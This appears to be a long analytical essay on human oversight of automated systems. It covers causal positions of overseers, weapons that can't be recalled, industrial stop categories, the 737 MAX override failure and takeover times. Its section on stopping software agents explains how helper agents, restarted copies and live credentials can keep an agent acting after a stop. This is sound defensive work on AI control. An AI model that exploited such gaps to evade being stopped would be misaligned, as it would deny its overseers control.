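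A switch is synchronous if a person can use it before the decision takes effect, however long the delay. If a bank holds its automated loan decisions until Friday evening and a reviewer can pull any of them before then, Baum and Laux count her as synchronous, "with latency". A reviewer who looks at each loan one minute after the bank has paid it out is asynchronous. Much real oversight is asynchronous too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that applies the taxonomy, classes its own case this way because people reviewed the system periodically and any correction came later.

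Every design choice restricts what a system will later do. To distinguish setting limits in advance from ordinary design, Baum and Laux require that the person set the limits while the system is in service, for a particular place of use, and be able to revise them in light of how the system behaves. The fleet manager meets these conditions, but the programmer did not when she wrote the robot's original code. She becomes a switch if she later sends out corrected versions.

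They also claim that only a synchronous switch can become necessary for a particular outcome. When Tom stops the robot, the stop would not have happened without him, so he is as necessary to that event as any gate. The analyst and the fleet manager, on their account, influence the process but never a single decision. This seems too strong. If the robot turns left at a junction because the manager barred the tram crossing ahead, it would have gone straight on without the manager, who therefore passes the but-for test for that turn. They can still make the weaker claim that the manager did not choose this turn and can't change it when the robot reaches the junction.

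### One driver, several positions

Baum and Laux's main example is a partly self-driving car. It asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It picks new routes around traffic by itself, but the driver can overrule it, so the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust the system's settings, such as its sensitivity or the distance at which it brakes, perhaps within a range fixed by law, the driver is a switch in advance for braking.

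Suppose a driver is half asleep when traffic builds up ahead. The car doesn't change lanes, because it is waiting for the driver's answer, but it takes the new route without one. Then a plastic bag blows across the road while the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the car brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. Even a fully alert driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react couldn't intervene before the car had slowed to 18 metres per second, and a vehicle following closely might have hit it by then. A less sensitive setting, chosen the day before, could have prevented the false alarm, but it would also make the car slower to brake for a child. The driver can choose one setting for both bags and children, but can't decide whether the car brakes for this particular bag.

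A driver has a separate position in the chain of causes for each of the car's functions, so "does the driver control the car?" has no single answer. Holding one position can also make a person less effective in another. Baum and Laux warn that a person who helps to run a process is poorly placed to check it, because of conflicts of interest and because people tend to go along with a machine they work with all day. Where only one person is available for both jobs, they suggest adding independent reviewers higher up in the organisation, or an interface that shows when the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

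### Causes without control, and control without causing

Suppose a clerk has to approve every payment that a program proposes, and approves them all without looking. The program proposes 400 payments a day, four of them to the wrong account. No payment goes out without the clerk's click, so the clerk is a necessary cause of every one. All four mistakes still go through, just as they would if the program paid by itself. The clerk could refuse any payment, which is more than Ines can do with her button, but can't tell which ones to refuse without looking. Refusing one in ten at random would stop an average of 0.4 mistakes a day and hold up about 40 correct payments.

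Whether this clerk has control but neglects it depends on why the clerk doesn't look. In an eight-hour day, 400 payments leave 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the employer has created an approval step that nobody could do well. If a glance at the account number is enough, the clerk could stop wrong payments and fails to. The estimate that Tom prevents 88% of collisions included how often he notices the danger. Calculated the same way, the clerk prevents 0% of wrong payments in either case, but deserves blame only if he or she could have checked.

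On a quiet afternoon, Tom is in the opposite position to the clerk. He watches the robot roll along an empty pavement and rightly leaves it alone. The lunch would have arrived in the same way without him. In Baum and Laux's terms, watchful non-intervention makes no causal difference to that output, but it certifies the output and changes what would have happened if the output had been defective. If the robot needed Tom's sign-off before it could deliver, he would be a gate, even if the sign-off were routine.

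| | The person could reliably have changed a bad output | The person could not |
|---|---|---|
| **The output needed the person's act** | A loan officer who reads each application and signs only the sound ones | A clerk who must approve every payment and never examines one |
| **The output did not need the person's act** | Tom, who watches an empty pavement and rightly does nothing | Ines, who watches the same pavement with a disconnected button |

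In the bottom row, Tom changed nothing by Baum and Laux's standard, which compares what happened with the default course. By the but-for test, his inaction helped the lunch arrive on time, because it would have been late if he had pressed his button. Many philosophers reach a verdict similar to Baum and Laux's by counting an omission as a cause only if the person ought to have acted. On that view, Tom's failure to press the button is a cause of a collision but not of an uneventful delivery.

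Baum and Laux tie the word "oversight" to switches. They define an overseer as a person who has been systematically prepared, and is in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene where necessary so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They conclude that being a gate is never enough to count as an overseer, and they read the requirement of effective oversight in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act the same way. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* infers that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight.

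The clerk's case supports this, but the careful loan officer's is harder to explain. She reads applications, refuses bad ones and prevents harm, yet she is a gate. Baum and Laux can say that one person may hold both roles, and that her refusals are good work inside the process rather than supervision of it. That is a reasonable way to use the word "supervision", but it makes no difference to whether she has effective control, because she can reliably stop a bad loan from going out.

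### Judging through the machine

Two people in the same causal position can still form their judgements differently, and Baum and Laux make this a separate dimension of their taxonomy. For example, a judge who weighs a computer's risk score against the case file and a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that overlays tissue boundaries on her view are both gates. Baum and Laux call the judge's arrangement complementary, because the judge could have reached the same judgement by other means, and the surgeon's hybrid, because she could not have formed the same judgement without the machine.

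Switches differ in the same way. The operator of a warehouse fleet who watches camera feeds judges independently of the robots' planning. A doctor who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may have learned to assess danger by the system's criteria, even when she overrules it. The difference is a matter of degree, but it affects control. The delivery robot had classed the pedestrian as a shadow. Tom sees a person if his screen shows the camera picture, but if it shows only a map with the software's own labels, he sees a shadow too and doesn't press his button, even though it works.

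### A weapon that nobody can recall

People can stop some weapons before launch but not afterwards. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Verdiesen (2024) treats this as a reason to doubt that meaningful human control is enough to address the problems of autonomous weapons. Verdiesen observes that engineers and soldiers ordinarily use "control" to mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and that nobody has this ability after an autonomous weapon is launched because no one can intervene. Verdiesen therefore proposes a broader idea of human oversight, which includes the institutions that supervise a weapon's use before and after an attack.

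The premise that nobody can intervene comes from the definition of the weapon. Verdiesen takes that definition from two Dutch government advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, which count a weapon as autonomous only if an attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". The two bodies kept this wording in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022). Other definitions leave this condition out. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, requires only that the weapon can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* even lists a class of human-supervised weapons designed so that operators can override them. Verdiesen's argument is sound for a weapon that has no recall, like Weapon A, but it does not apply to Weapon B, whose operator has a switch, though perhaps a poor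 one.

The commander, like the archer, has control until the release. According to Verdiesen, even after launch the weapon has at most "executive autonomy", meaning that it chooses how to reach a goal a human has set.

The Dutch advisers stopped using "in the loop" and "on the loop" in their 2022 report because the terms had not helped international efforts to agree on concepts and rules. They used Amoroso and Tamburrini's five-level scale instead. But that scale also separates a human who must approve the targets from one who can abort the attack, so it keeps the same distinction. The advisers rely on a similar point when they say that the public is wrong to call the Reaper drone a killer robot, since its crew flies it remotely and can make adjustments at any time.

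### Where does the process begin?

The commander is a gate in a process that runs from planning to impact, since nothing happens without the commander's decision, but a process that runs from launch to impact includes no human at all. The Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV leaned towards the longer process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), which stresses the crucial role of humans in decisions before deployment. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this the "wider loop" and find it too permissive. They concede that it has some use when planners already know that a military target exists and where it is, but find it of little help when the weapon searches for targets of opportunity. They consider it deeply problematic when civilians are present, because the state then owes those civilians care but has no agent who can still influence events.

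Their examples show that who selects a target can depend on how the attack is described. Some missiles can be fired in a group at several tanks that a human has already identified, and they coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile selects its own target if it is described alone, but when the attack is described as a whole, a human decided to destroy that particular line of tanks, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think nobody could question that the decisions belong to the human. They judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches for targets inside a "kill box", an area marked out by the operator. The operator must believe there are valid targets in the box, but the missile picks them, so a link between the human and the target is missing. An early version that worked only this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force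 asked for a modification that let a human select the target by laser.

Baum and Laux acknowledge that their categories depend on how one draws the boundaries of the process, but they offer no general rule for drawing them. Without such a rule, the process can be defined so broadly that almost anyone counts as a gate. For example, if a bank's computers could not issue loan decisions until an electrician restored the power, the bank could describe the electrician as a human in the loop.

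The relevant process begins when a hazard can first arise and ends when the harm is beyond repair, and a person matters for control only if they can act on the hazard during that time. The electrician cannot affect whether a given loan is unsound. The commander who chose which line of tanks to attack acted within the process if the hazard is that the missiles will attack the wrong line. But if the hazard is that a civilian will walk in after launch, the process starts with the launch, and the commander's approval came too early to take the civilian into account. A weapon that circles for six hours leaves far more time for someone to wander into the area than a missile that strikes thirty seconds after launch, and the commander approved the attack on the basis of who was there at the start. Limits on where and how long a weapon may search can make such an arrival less likely, though whether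 they can amount to meaningful control is a separate dispute.

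## What must a stop, an override or a takeover achieve?

A person in a position to intervene still needs an action that works. Stopping the machine is the most familiar option, but an overseer may also want to pause it, refuse one of its decisions, steer it by hand or repair what it has done. These actions differ in what they change and how long they last, so a system that offers only one of them can leave its overseer unable to deal with a hazard that calls for another.

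### Eight ways to step in

Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses the example of a car that parks itself. The driver picks a space, starts the manoeuvre and can then stand on the pavement and watch. In a conventional car she would check and correct the steering and speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. The self-parking car does this itself and, by default, finishes parking without her.

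If a group of preschoolers comes along, the driver can *pause* the car until they have passed. A pause interrupts the movement but keeps the plan, so a car that was going to roll over the soil around a tree will still do so afterwards. The pause lasts until the driver ends it or a preset time runs out. A timer is risky near children, because one of them may still be behind the car when it expires. But Herrmann also describes lorry drivers who switch off their brake assistant near motorway slip roads, where merging cars trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time and signals when it comes back on would be safer for them.

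A *halt* ends the manoeuvre until someone restarts it, and leaves the car wherever it stopped, perhaps partly in the traffic. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes after which the system carries on, which excludes emergency stops. Such changes are useful partly because restarting after an emergency stop can be slow and costly, so people put off pressing the button. That is a good reason to offer milder options as well, but a halt still makes the system depart from its default course, which is what matters for control.

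With a *veto*, the driver refuses a space that the car has proposed. This cancels only that decision and does not determine what happens instead, so the car may propose a worse space next. In one of Herrmann's factory examples, an AI system predicts that a pump will fail and the plant operator rejects the warning. The pump keeps running, and any fault it has remains.

An *override* replaces the system's decision with the person's. The driver chooses the space under the street lamp, and the car parks there. The override covers only the choice of space, so the car still chooses its own path into it, past the tree. Tomorrow it will choose a space by its old criteria again.

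*Redirection* changes the goal of a process already under way. If the street turns out to be too narrow, the driver can send the car to a garage round the corner without cancelling the job and starting again. The new goal holds until the job is done, and the car drives the same way as before.

In a *takeover*, the driver steers and brakes until she hands the job back. She can also take over only part of the driving, for instance by pressing a button each time the car should change direction. The automatic system stays active in the background, and Herrmann allows for a design in which the system itself ends the takeover if the driver's actions might lead to danger. This could save a driver who is about to hit a wall, but the system would also take back control if a faulty sensor detected a wall that wasn't there.

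A *change of parameters* affects how the system makes a whole class of decisions. The driver might set the car to turn back at a greater distance from obstacles, which keeps it off the tree's soil. The new value applies from the next turning point onwards and does not affect a movement the car is already making. The designer decides how long the change lasts. In Herrmann's example of an office coffee machine, someone who wants more water in one cup should not leave the next person with weak coffee. When people keep making the same adjustment, Herrmann recommends changing the system permanently, which he calls reconfiguration.

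Finally, a *reversal of effects* changes the world rather than the car's plans. If the car has already rolled onto the soil around the tree, the driver can back it off, but the soil stays compacted. A reversal also leaves the cause in place, so the car may do the same thing again.

Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they demand, from a simple pause to managing several processes that affect one another. The ranking comes from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments, and Herrmann had found no complete interface of the kind the chapter recommends. So nobody yet knows whether users would find such an interface easy. The interventions differ whether or not it is easy to use, and a designer can check which one would deal with each hazard.

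### How engineers design a stop

Industrial machines have had stop buttons for a long time, and the standards for them are detailed. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines that engineers know as IEC 60204-1, has three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, describes them:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
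- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings it to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power at once can stop a machine more slowly than braking it. The delivery robot from earlier, moving at 1.5 metres per second, brakes to a standstill in one second and 0.75 metres. If a category 0 stop left it to coast, losing 0.3 metres per second every second, it would roll for five seconds and 3.75 metres, and on a downhill pavement it might not stop at all. Many machines therefore have brakes that clamp when they lose power. A category 0 stop has the advantage of relying on very little in a machine that may be broken, whereas a controlled stop relies on the drives to do the braking.

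The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* allows categories 0 and 1 for emergency shutdown, but not category 2. Universal Robots makes its red emergency button a category 1 stop, but uses category 2 when somebody breaks a light curtain around the robot. The robot then stays powered, checks that it is standing still and can resume automatically. This is compatible with wenglor's rule if the rule applies only to emergency stops. People routinely walk through light curtains while the robot is working properly, whereas someone may press the emergency button because the robot is malfunctioning.

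ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the requirements for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger one. The stop must be available at all times and take priority over every other function, but it must not disable protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must stay in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. It must also supplement guards and other safeguards, not replace them.

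The most demanding requirement is that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. The designer must do that thinking in advance, so that the stop ends the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or needing further human action. Tom's button doesn't meet this requirement, because on a tram crossing it would leave the robot on the rails. The ISO standard allows an emergency stop to trigger other movements, such as reversing, so a better button might make the robot back off the rails, though this would help only if nobody were standing behind it. The standard does not apply where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

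The stop must also work when the controller has failed. Suppose Tom's command passes through the same computer that drives the robot, and that computer freezes once in 10,000 hours. The button will work in nearly every routine test, but it will do nothing whenever the computer freezes with the wheels still turning. The relevant measure of reliability is how often the stop works in the situations that call for it.

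Machine builders keep the means of stopping a robot separate from the system that controls it. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires every robot system to have an independent emergency stop as well as a protective one. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the United States workplace safety agency, describes limiting devices that do not depend on the robot's control program, so they stop the robot at the edge of its permitted space even if the program directs it further.

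A stop control can also fail, and a good design makes the machine stop when that happens. OSHA gives the example of an enabling device, a switch that a worker holds while teaching a robot its movements. The robot moves only while the worker keeps the switch in its middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in alarm. Because movement depends on a continuing signal, a broken wire can also stop the robot.

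The same idea would help Tom, whose radio link loses one stop command in fifty. His desk could send the robot a signal five times a second, and the robot would brake whenever it missed five in a row. Tom would stop the robot by switching off the signal, so no lost message could prevent the stop. If each signal had an independent one-in-fifty chance of being lost, the robot would brake unnecessarily about once in two years of non-stop driving. Real radio links tend to lose several messages together, so false stops would be more frequent. The stop would also take effect after a second instead of half a second, leaving Tom less time to decide. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. For this robot on a pavement, an unnecessary stop is usually better than a missed one.

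### What is a safe state?

Every stop assumes a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the machine without it causing harm. Engineers choose the stop category and the fallback for failures with that state in mind. A toaster or a table saw is usually safe without power, which may be why people see pulling the plug as the ultimate form of control.

Cutting a machine's power isn't always safe, even in a factory. OSHA warns that a leaking hydraulic line can let a robot's arm drop on a worker, and that springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can store dangerous energy. Leuze, which makes safety equipment, notes that a vertical axis without a brake can fall after someone has correctly shut off its compressed air. ISO notes that magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, may need to stay on during a stop. For lifting machines, the European Union's regulation requires that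 loads not fall freely even if the power fails completely.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help. Its safe state is on the ground, possibly hours away, and its flight controls have to keep working until it gets there. Similarly, switching off a ventilator that breathes for a patient ends the danger of air at the wrong pressure, but the patient may suffocate within minutes. The staff need a second ventilator or a hand-squeezed bag ready before they switch off the first. For such machines, a good intervention removes the faulty function and keeps the essential service going.

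Whether a state is safe can also depend on where the machine is and how long it stays there. The self-parking car is safe if it halts inside a parking space, but not across a cycle lane. A ventilator running on its battery is safe only until the battery runs out. So the stop's designer has to establish where the machine will be when someone stops it, and who will deal with it next.

### The override that failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

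Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading, and the pilots had several ways to resist it.

The system, called MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. One activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. If the pilots corrected this and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after their correction ended. Several activations could move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to counter by pulling on the control column.

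On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also interrupted automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS. Thumb switches on the control columns moved the stabiliser electrically and overrode MCAS while a pilot pressed them, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two cutout switches between the seats removed electric power from the stabiliser's motor, which stopped MCAS for good but also disabled the thumb switches. On earlier 737s, pilots could cut off the automatic movements and keep the thumb switches, but after a cutout on the MAX they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

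Indonesia's transport safety committee described the first crash in its final report of 2019. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS with the thumb switches more than twenty times and kept the aircraft flying. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset each new activation, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The crew never used the cutout switches, and their manuals didn't describe MCAS. The day before, another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft. They used the cutout switches, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and flew on to Jakarta.

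The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, according to the preliminary report that Ethiopia's accident investigators published in April 2019. Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and MCAS soon moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The pilots partly corrected this, MCAS moved it down to 0.4, and they brought it back to 2.3. They cut off the power less than a minute after MCAS first activated. The flight recorder then shows another automatic command but no movement of the stabiliser, so the cutout worked.

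But the cutout left the stabiliser much too far nose-down. The engines stayed near take-off thrust and the aircraft kept accelerating, which increased the force of the air on the tail. The first officer tried to adjust the stabiliser by hand and said it wasn't working. About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the recorder shows two short electric corrections, so the power must have been back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

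The Ethiopian crew achieved a halt, but they also needed a reversal of effects. They would have had a better chance if they had used the thumb switches to bring the stabiliser all the way back before cutting the power. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had noted in a directive that pilots could use electric trim in this way before the cutout. An override is fragile when it depends on doing two steps in the right order while alarms sound and both pilots pull hard on their columns.

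The investigators disagreed about how much of this was the crew's fault. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 blamed MCAS. The American transport safety board agreed that MCAS was one of the causes but said the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, and it criticised how they managed thrust and speed. Even if the board is right that a crew could have saved the aircraft, effective control requires that the person can succeed reliably. Crews met this fault on three known flights, and only one landed. Three flights are too few for a good estimate of how often crews would succeed, but Boeing also had no grounds for treating the switches as a dependable safeguard.

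Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA let the aircraft carry passengers again in November 2020. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling the column. The last limit is the most useful for other machines, because it is hard to make people stronger or faster, but a designer can limit an automatic system so that the simplest override is strong enough to counter it.

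### Stopping a software agent

An AI agent is usually a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out through a tool such as an email program or a payment system, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. People who want to stop an agent have several of the same problems as the pilots, even though an agent has no moving parts to brake.

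Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Their report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety. They call an agent interruptible if its human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and if the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

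They ask developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. If a user types "stop" into the chat, the model receives it as more text, and the agent stops only if the model complies. A mechanism outside the loop blocks the tools or ends the program that runs the model, whatever the model outputs. This is the software equivalent of OSHA's limiting device. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends such a mechanism for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents to disable the back key or the functions that close a program.

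Bengio and colleagues also want responses to be proportionate to the problem. One framework they describe, from IBM, has a "containment ladder" that starts by slowing the agent's tool use, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch. The milder steps should make people less reluctant to act on a weak suspicion, which is also why Herrmann wants a pause button beside the emergency stop.

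For example, a shop's agent might be sending out refunds of €20 each when the owner notices that it is reading the wrong column of a spreadsheet and presses stop. By then, the agent has sent 200 refunds, and refund 201 is on its way to the bank, which hasn't answered. If the button kills the program instantly, the shop may have no record of whether the bank paid refund 201. Anyone who finishes the job later could then pay that customer twice or not at all.

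*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies interruption and takeover as two controls that regulators could require. Interruption pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user takes control of the agent's working environment, such as the browser in OpenAI's Operator, or of particular steps in its plan, as in the research system Cocoa. Feng and colleagues point out that both controls depend on what happens to actions in progress. The agent could abort at once or finish its current step, and after a takeover someone may need to undo its half-finished actions. For example, a user who takes over the shop's refunds at number 201 inherits the unanswered payment request.

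The stop categories carry over quite well. Immediately killing the program and withdrawing its access to the bank resembles category 0. Letting it complete refund 201 and record the result before withdrawing its access resembles category 1, and pausing it with its access intact resembles category 2. Category 1 seems best for small refunds. But if the current step would delete the customer database, the owner should want it aborted, even if that makes the restart messy.

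Feng and colleagues surveyed the systems' interfaces, which shows which controls exist but not how well they stop the systems. They recommend that outside evaluators check that each control behaves as expected. For a stop button, that would mean pressing it mid-task and seeing what keeps running. They also want the law to require these controls even where developers already offer them, because a company might later remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

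Work that the agent has handed to others might carry on after the agent is stopped. If the shop's agent has given four helper agents 60 refunds each, and each helper sends one per second, they will keep sending out €80 a second after the main agent is stopped, and within a minute they will have sent all €4,800. The European Union's machinery rules require a stop control to be able to stop related equipment too, if leaving it running may be dangerous. Practice for software agents is less settled. Bengio and colleagues describe limits on how many agents may run at once and how far they may delegate, which keep down the number of things to stop. They leave to future research how to retire an agent safely, including how to end its helpers and background tasks and how to revoke its credentials, the digital keys that give it access to other systems.

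Copies of the agent also make it harder to stop. Many servers automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, and they may treat a killed agent as one that crashed. A new copy could then be sending refunds within seconds. Under ISO's requirement that a stop remain in force until a person resets it, the stop would have to block new copies as well as end the current one. The owner could also ask the bank to cancel the agent's credentials. That stops payments from every copy that uses them, including copies nobody knew about, but the copies keep running and may still email customers about refunds that won't arrive.

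Stopping the agent does not reverse the 200 refunds it has already sent. Several of the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues review call for ways to undo an agent's actions, and Google Cloud proposes "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions into chunks that someone can reverse as a unit. Their division of labour makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects. Undoing actions can work well for files if the system saves a copy before each change, but it works less well when other people have acted in the meantime. Restoring yesterday's database would also erase today's genuine orders, and a customer who has spent a mistaken refund may be slow to pay it back.

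When nobody can undo an effect, control has to come before the action. IMDA's framework asks organisations to require human approval for irreversible steps. A less demanding method for the shop is to have the bank hold each refund for ten minutes before paying it. If the main agent sends 260 refunds at one per second, it finishes in under five minutes, and the owner then has more than five minutes to cancel the whole batch before the bank pays the first refund.

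## What must the person know, and how quickly must they act?

A working control prevents harm only if someone notices the problem and chooses the right action in time. Suppose a bank holds a shop's refunds for ten minutes, which gives the owner time to cancel them. The owner may be out at lunch, or may see the refunds and mistake them for normal ones.

Sterz and colleagues set out what a person needs for this. They start from the aim of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. The oversight person is the human assigned to watch a system and step in when needed. On their account this person is effective if and only if they have four things:

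- *Causal power*: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

Ines's stop button is disconnected, so it is a pseudo-option and gives her no causal power. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for fun. A stop button that costs a factory €50,000 per press therefore still gives a person causal power, though they may be slow to use it.

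Epistemic access doesn't require complete knowledge. Tom doesn't need to know why the software mistook a pedestrian for a shadow, as long as he can see the pedestrian and knows what his button does. Self-control can fail without anyone being at fault. One of their examples is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

The last condition separates effective oversight from effective control. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person can reliably change what the system does, and so has control over it, but uses that control to cause the harm that the oversight was meant to prevent.

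Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep the conditions vague, using words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", because a factory robot and an admissions system call for different amounts of knowledge and power. The conditions therefore work well as a checklist, but an employer can't learn from them how often a person who meets them will prevent the harm.

### Are effective overseers just responsible people?

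Sterz and colleagues also make the bolder claim that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. They argue that these conditions match, one for one, what most accounts of responsibility require. On this view, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. One attractive consequence is that a company loses its grounds for blaming overseers if it denies them time or information.

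If someone could have prevented a harm, knew how, and was free to do so, it is usually fair to hold them responsible. It is harder to defend the claim that a person who fails any of these conditions is not responsible. Suppose Tom drinks a bottle of wine before his shift and sleeps through the collision. While he is asleep he knows nothing about the pedestrian and can't press anything, so he fails two of the three conditions, but most people would still hold him responsible.

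Sterz and colleagues could reply that Tom met all three conditions when he opened the bottle. That seems right, but then the responsibility and effectiveness they equate depend on different times. Tom is responsible for the collision because of what he did in the afternoon, while his effectiveness depends on what he can do in the last few seconds. So he can be responsible for a collision he was in no state to prevent. An employer who wants to know whether the pedestrian is safe has to check whether Tom meets the conditions when he would need to act.

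### The time margin

Tom had just under five seconds to press his button. This was his time margin, the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when an intervention still prevents the harm. He had to look, think and press the button within that time.

An invented system, meant only as an illustration, shows how a margin can run out while the controls keep working. Let $x(t)$ be how far the system is from where it should be at step $t$, and let $u(t)$ be the operator's correction, which has a limited strength:

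$$x(t+1) = 2\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad -1 \le u(t) \le 1.$$

Without correction, the deviation doubles at every step, going from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. An operator who begins at 0.8 and corrects at full strength brings it to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and then to 0.2, and a last correction of −0.4 brings it to zero. If the operator begins one step later, at 1.6, the deviation grows to 2.2, 3.4 and then 5.8 even at full strength. The dividing line is at 1, where a full correction just cancels the growth.

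This system passes the rank test, which assumes that inputs can be any size. Without a limit, a correction of −3.2 would bring the system from 1.6 to zero in one step. With the limit, the late operator's correction still has an effect, because the deviation reaches 2.2 instead of 3.2. But the operator can no longer bring the deviation back, and so has a causal influence on the system without controlling it.

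Stronger controls give the operator little extra time. Doubling the maximum correction adds only one step, because it moves the dividing line from 1 to 2, which makes a deviation of 1.6 recoverable but not one of 3.2. Detecting the deviation when it is half as large also adds one step, and may be much easier. The Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar problem, because its stabiliser became harder to move by hand as the aircraft flew faster.

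### Multiplying the chances

A second illustration, also with invented numbers, concerns how often the person succeeds. Suppose an overseer has a 0.9 chance of noticing a fault. Having noticed it, they have a 0.8 chance of diagnosing it correctly, and having diagnosed it, a 0.7 chance of acting in time. If they do act in time, the button works with a chance of 0.99. The chance that all of this goes well is

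$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.99 \approx 0.50.$$

Each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, so multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent. The overseer fails about half the time, even though each step is likely to succeed. A button that always worked would raise the overall chance of success only from 49.9% to 50.4%. Raising the chance of acting in time from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 64%.

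If the same action is right whatever the fault, the overseer doesn't have to diagnose it. Dropping that step brings the total to 62%, and probably higher, because the time saved makes it easier to act before the deadline. This is another advantage of a stop that leads to a safe state from any state.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates efforts to cut payment errors in the American food-aid programme. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors get corrected. The simulation also covers other percentages. If reviewers check only flagged cases, raising the share of flagged errors they correct from 60% to 100% increases the number of jurisdictions that reach the target from 17 to 21. If ordinary review continues alongside the flags, 24 jurisdictions reach it even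 when reviewers correct only 60% of flagged errors. Continuing ordinary review helps more in this simulation than making reviewers perfect, because ordinary review can also catch errors that the AI never flags.

### How quickly do drivers take over?

Researchers have measured human intervention most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all done in driving simulators. They define takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver takes over by braking, steering or pressing a button. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit.

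*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants saw a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds, probably because they were in no hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future studies to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

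People take over faster when the situation is urgent, when they have no handheld device or visual task, and when the request comes as a sound or vibration instead of only on a display. All three analyses of the data showed this: comparisons of conditions within a study, correlations across studies, and a statistical model combining both. People were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so laboratory times may be too short for a driver who is out of practice because their car hasn't needed help for a year.

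Drivers take over more slowly when they are warned earlier, but they still gain time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened the takeover by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, leaving drivers at least 0.7 seconds more. But Liang and colleagues find that very early warnings add little further safety, and drivers may dismiss them as false alarms.

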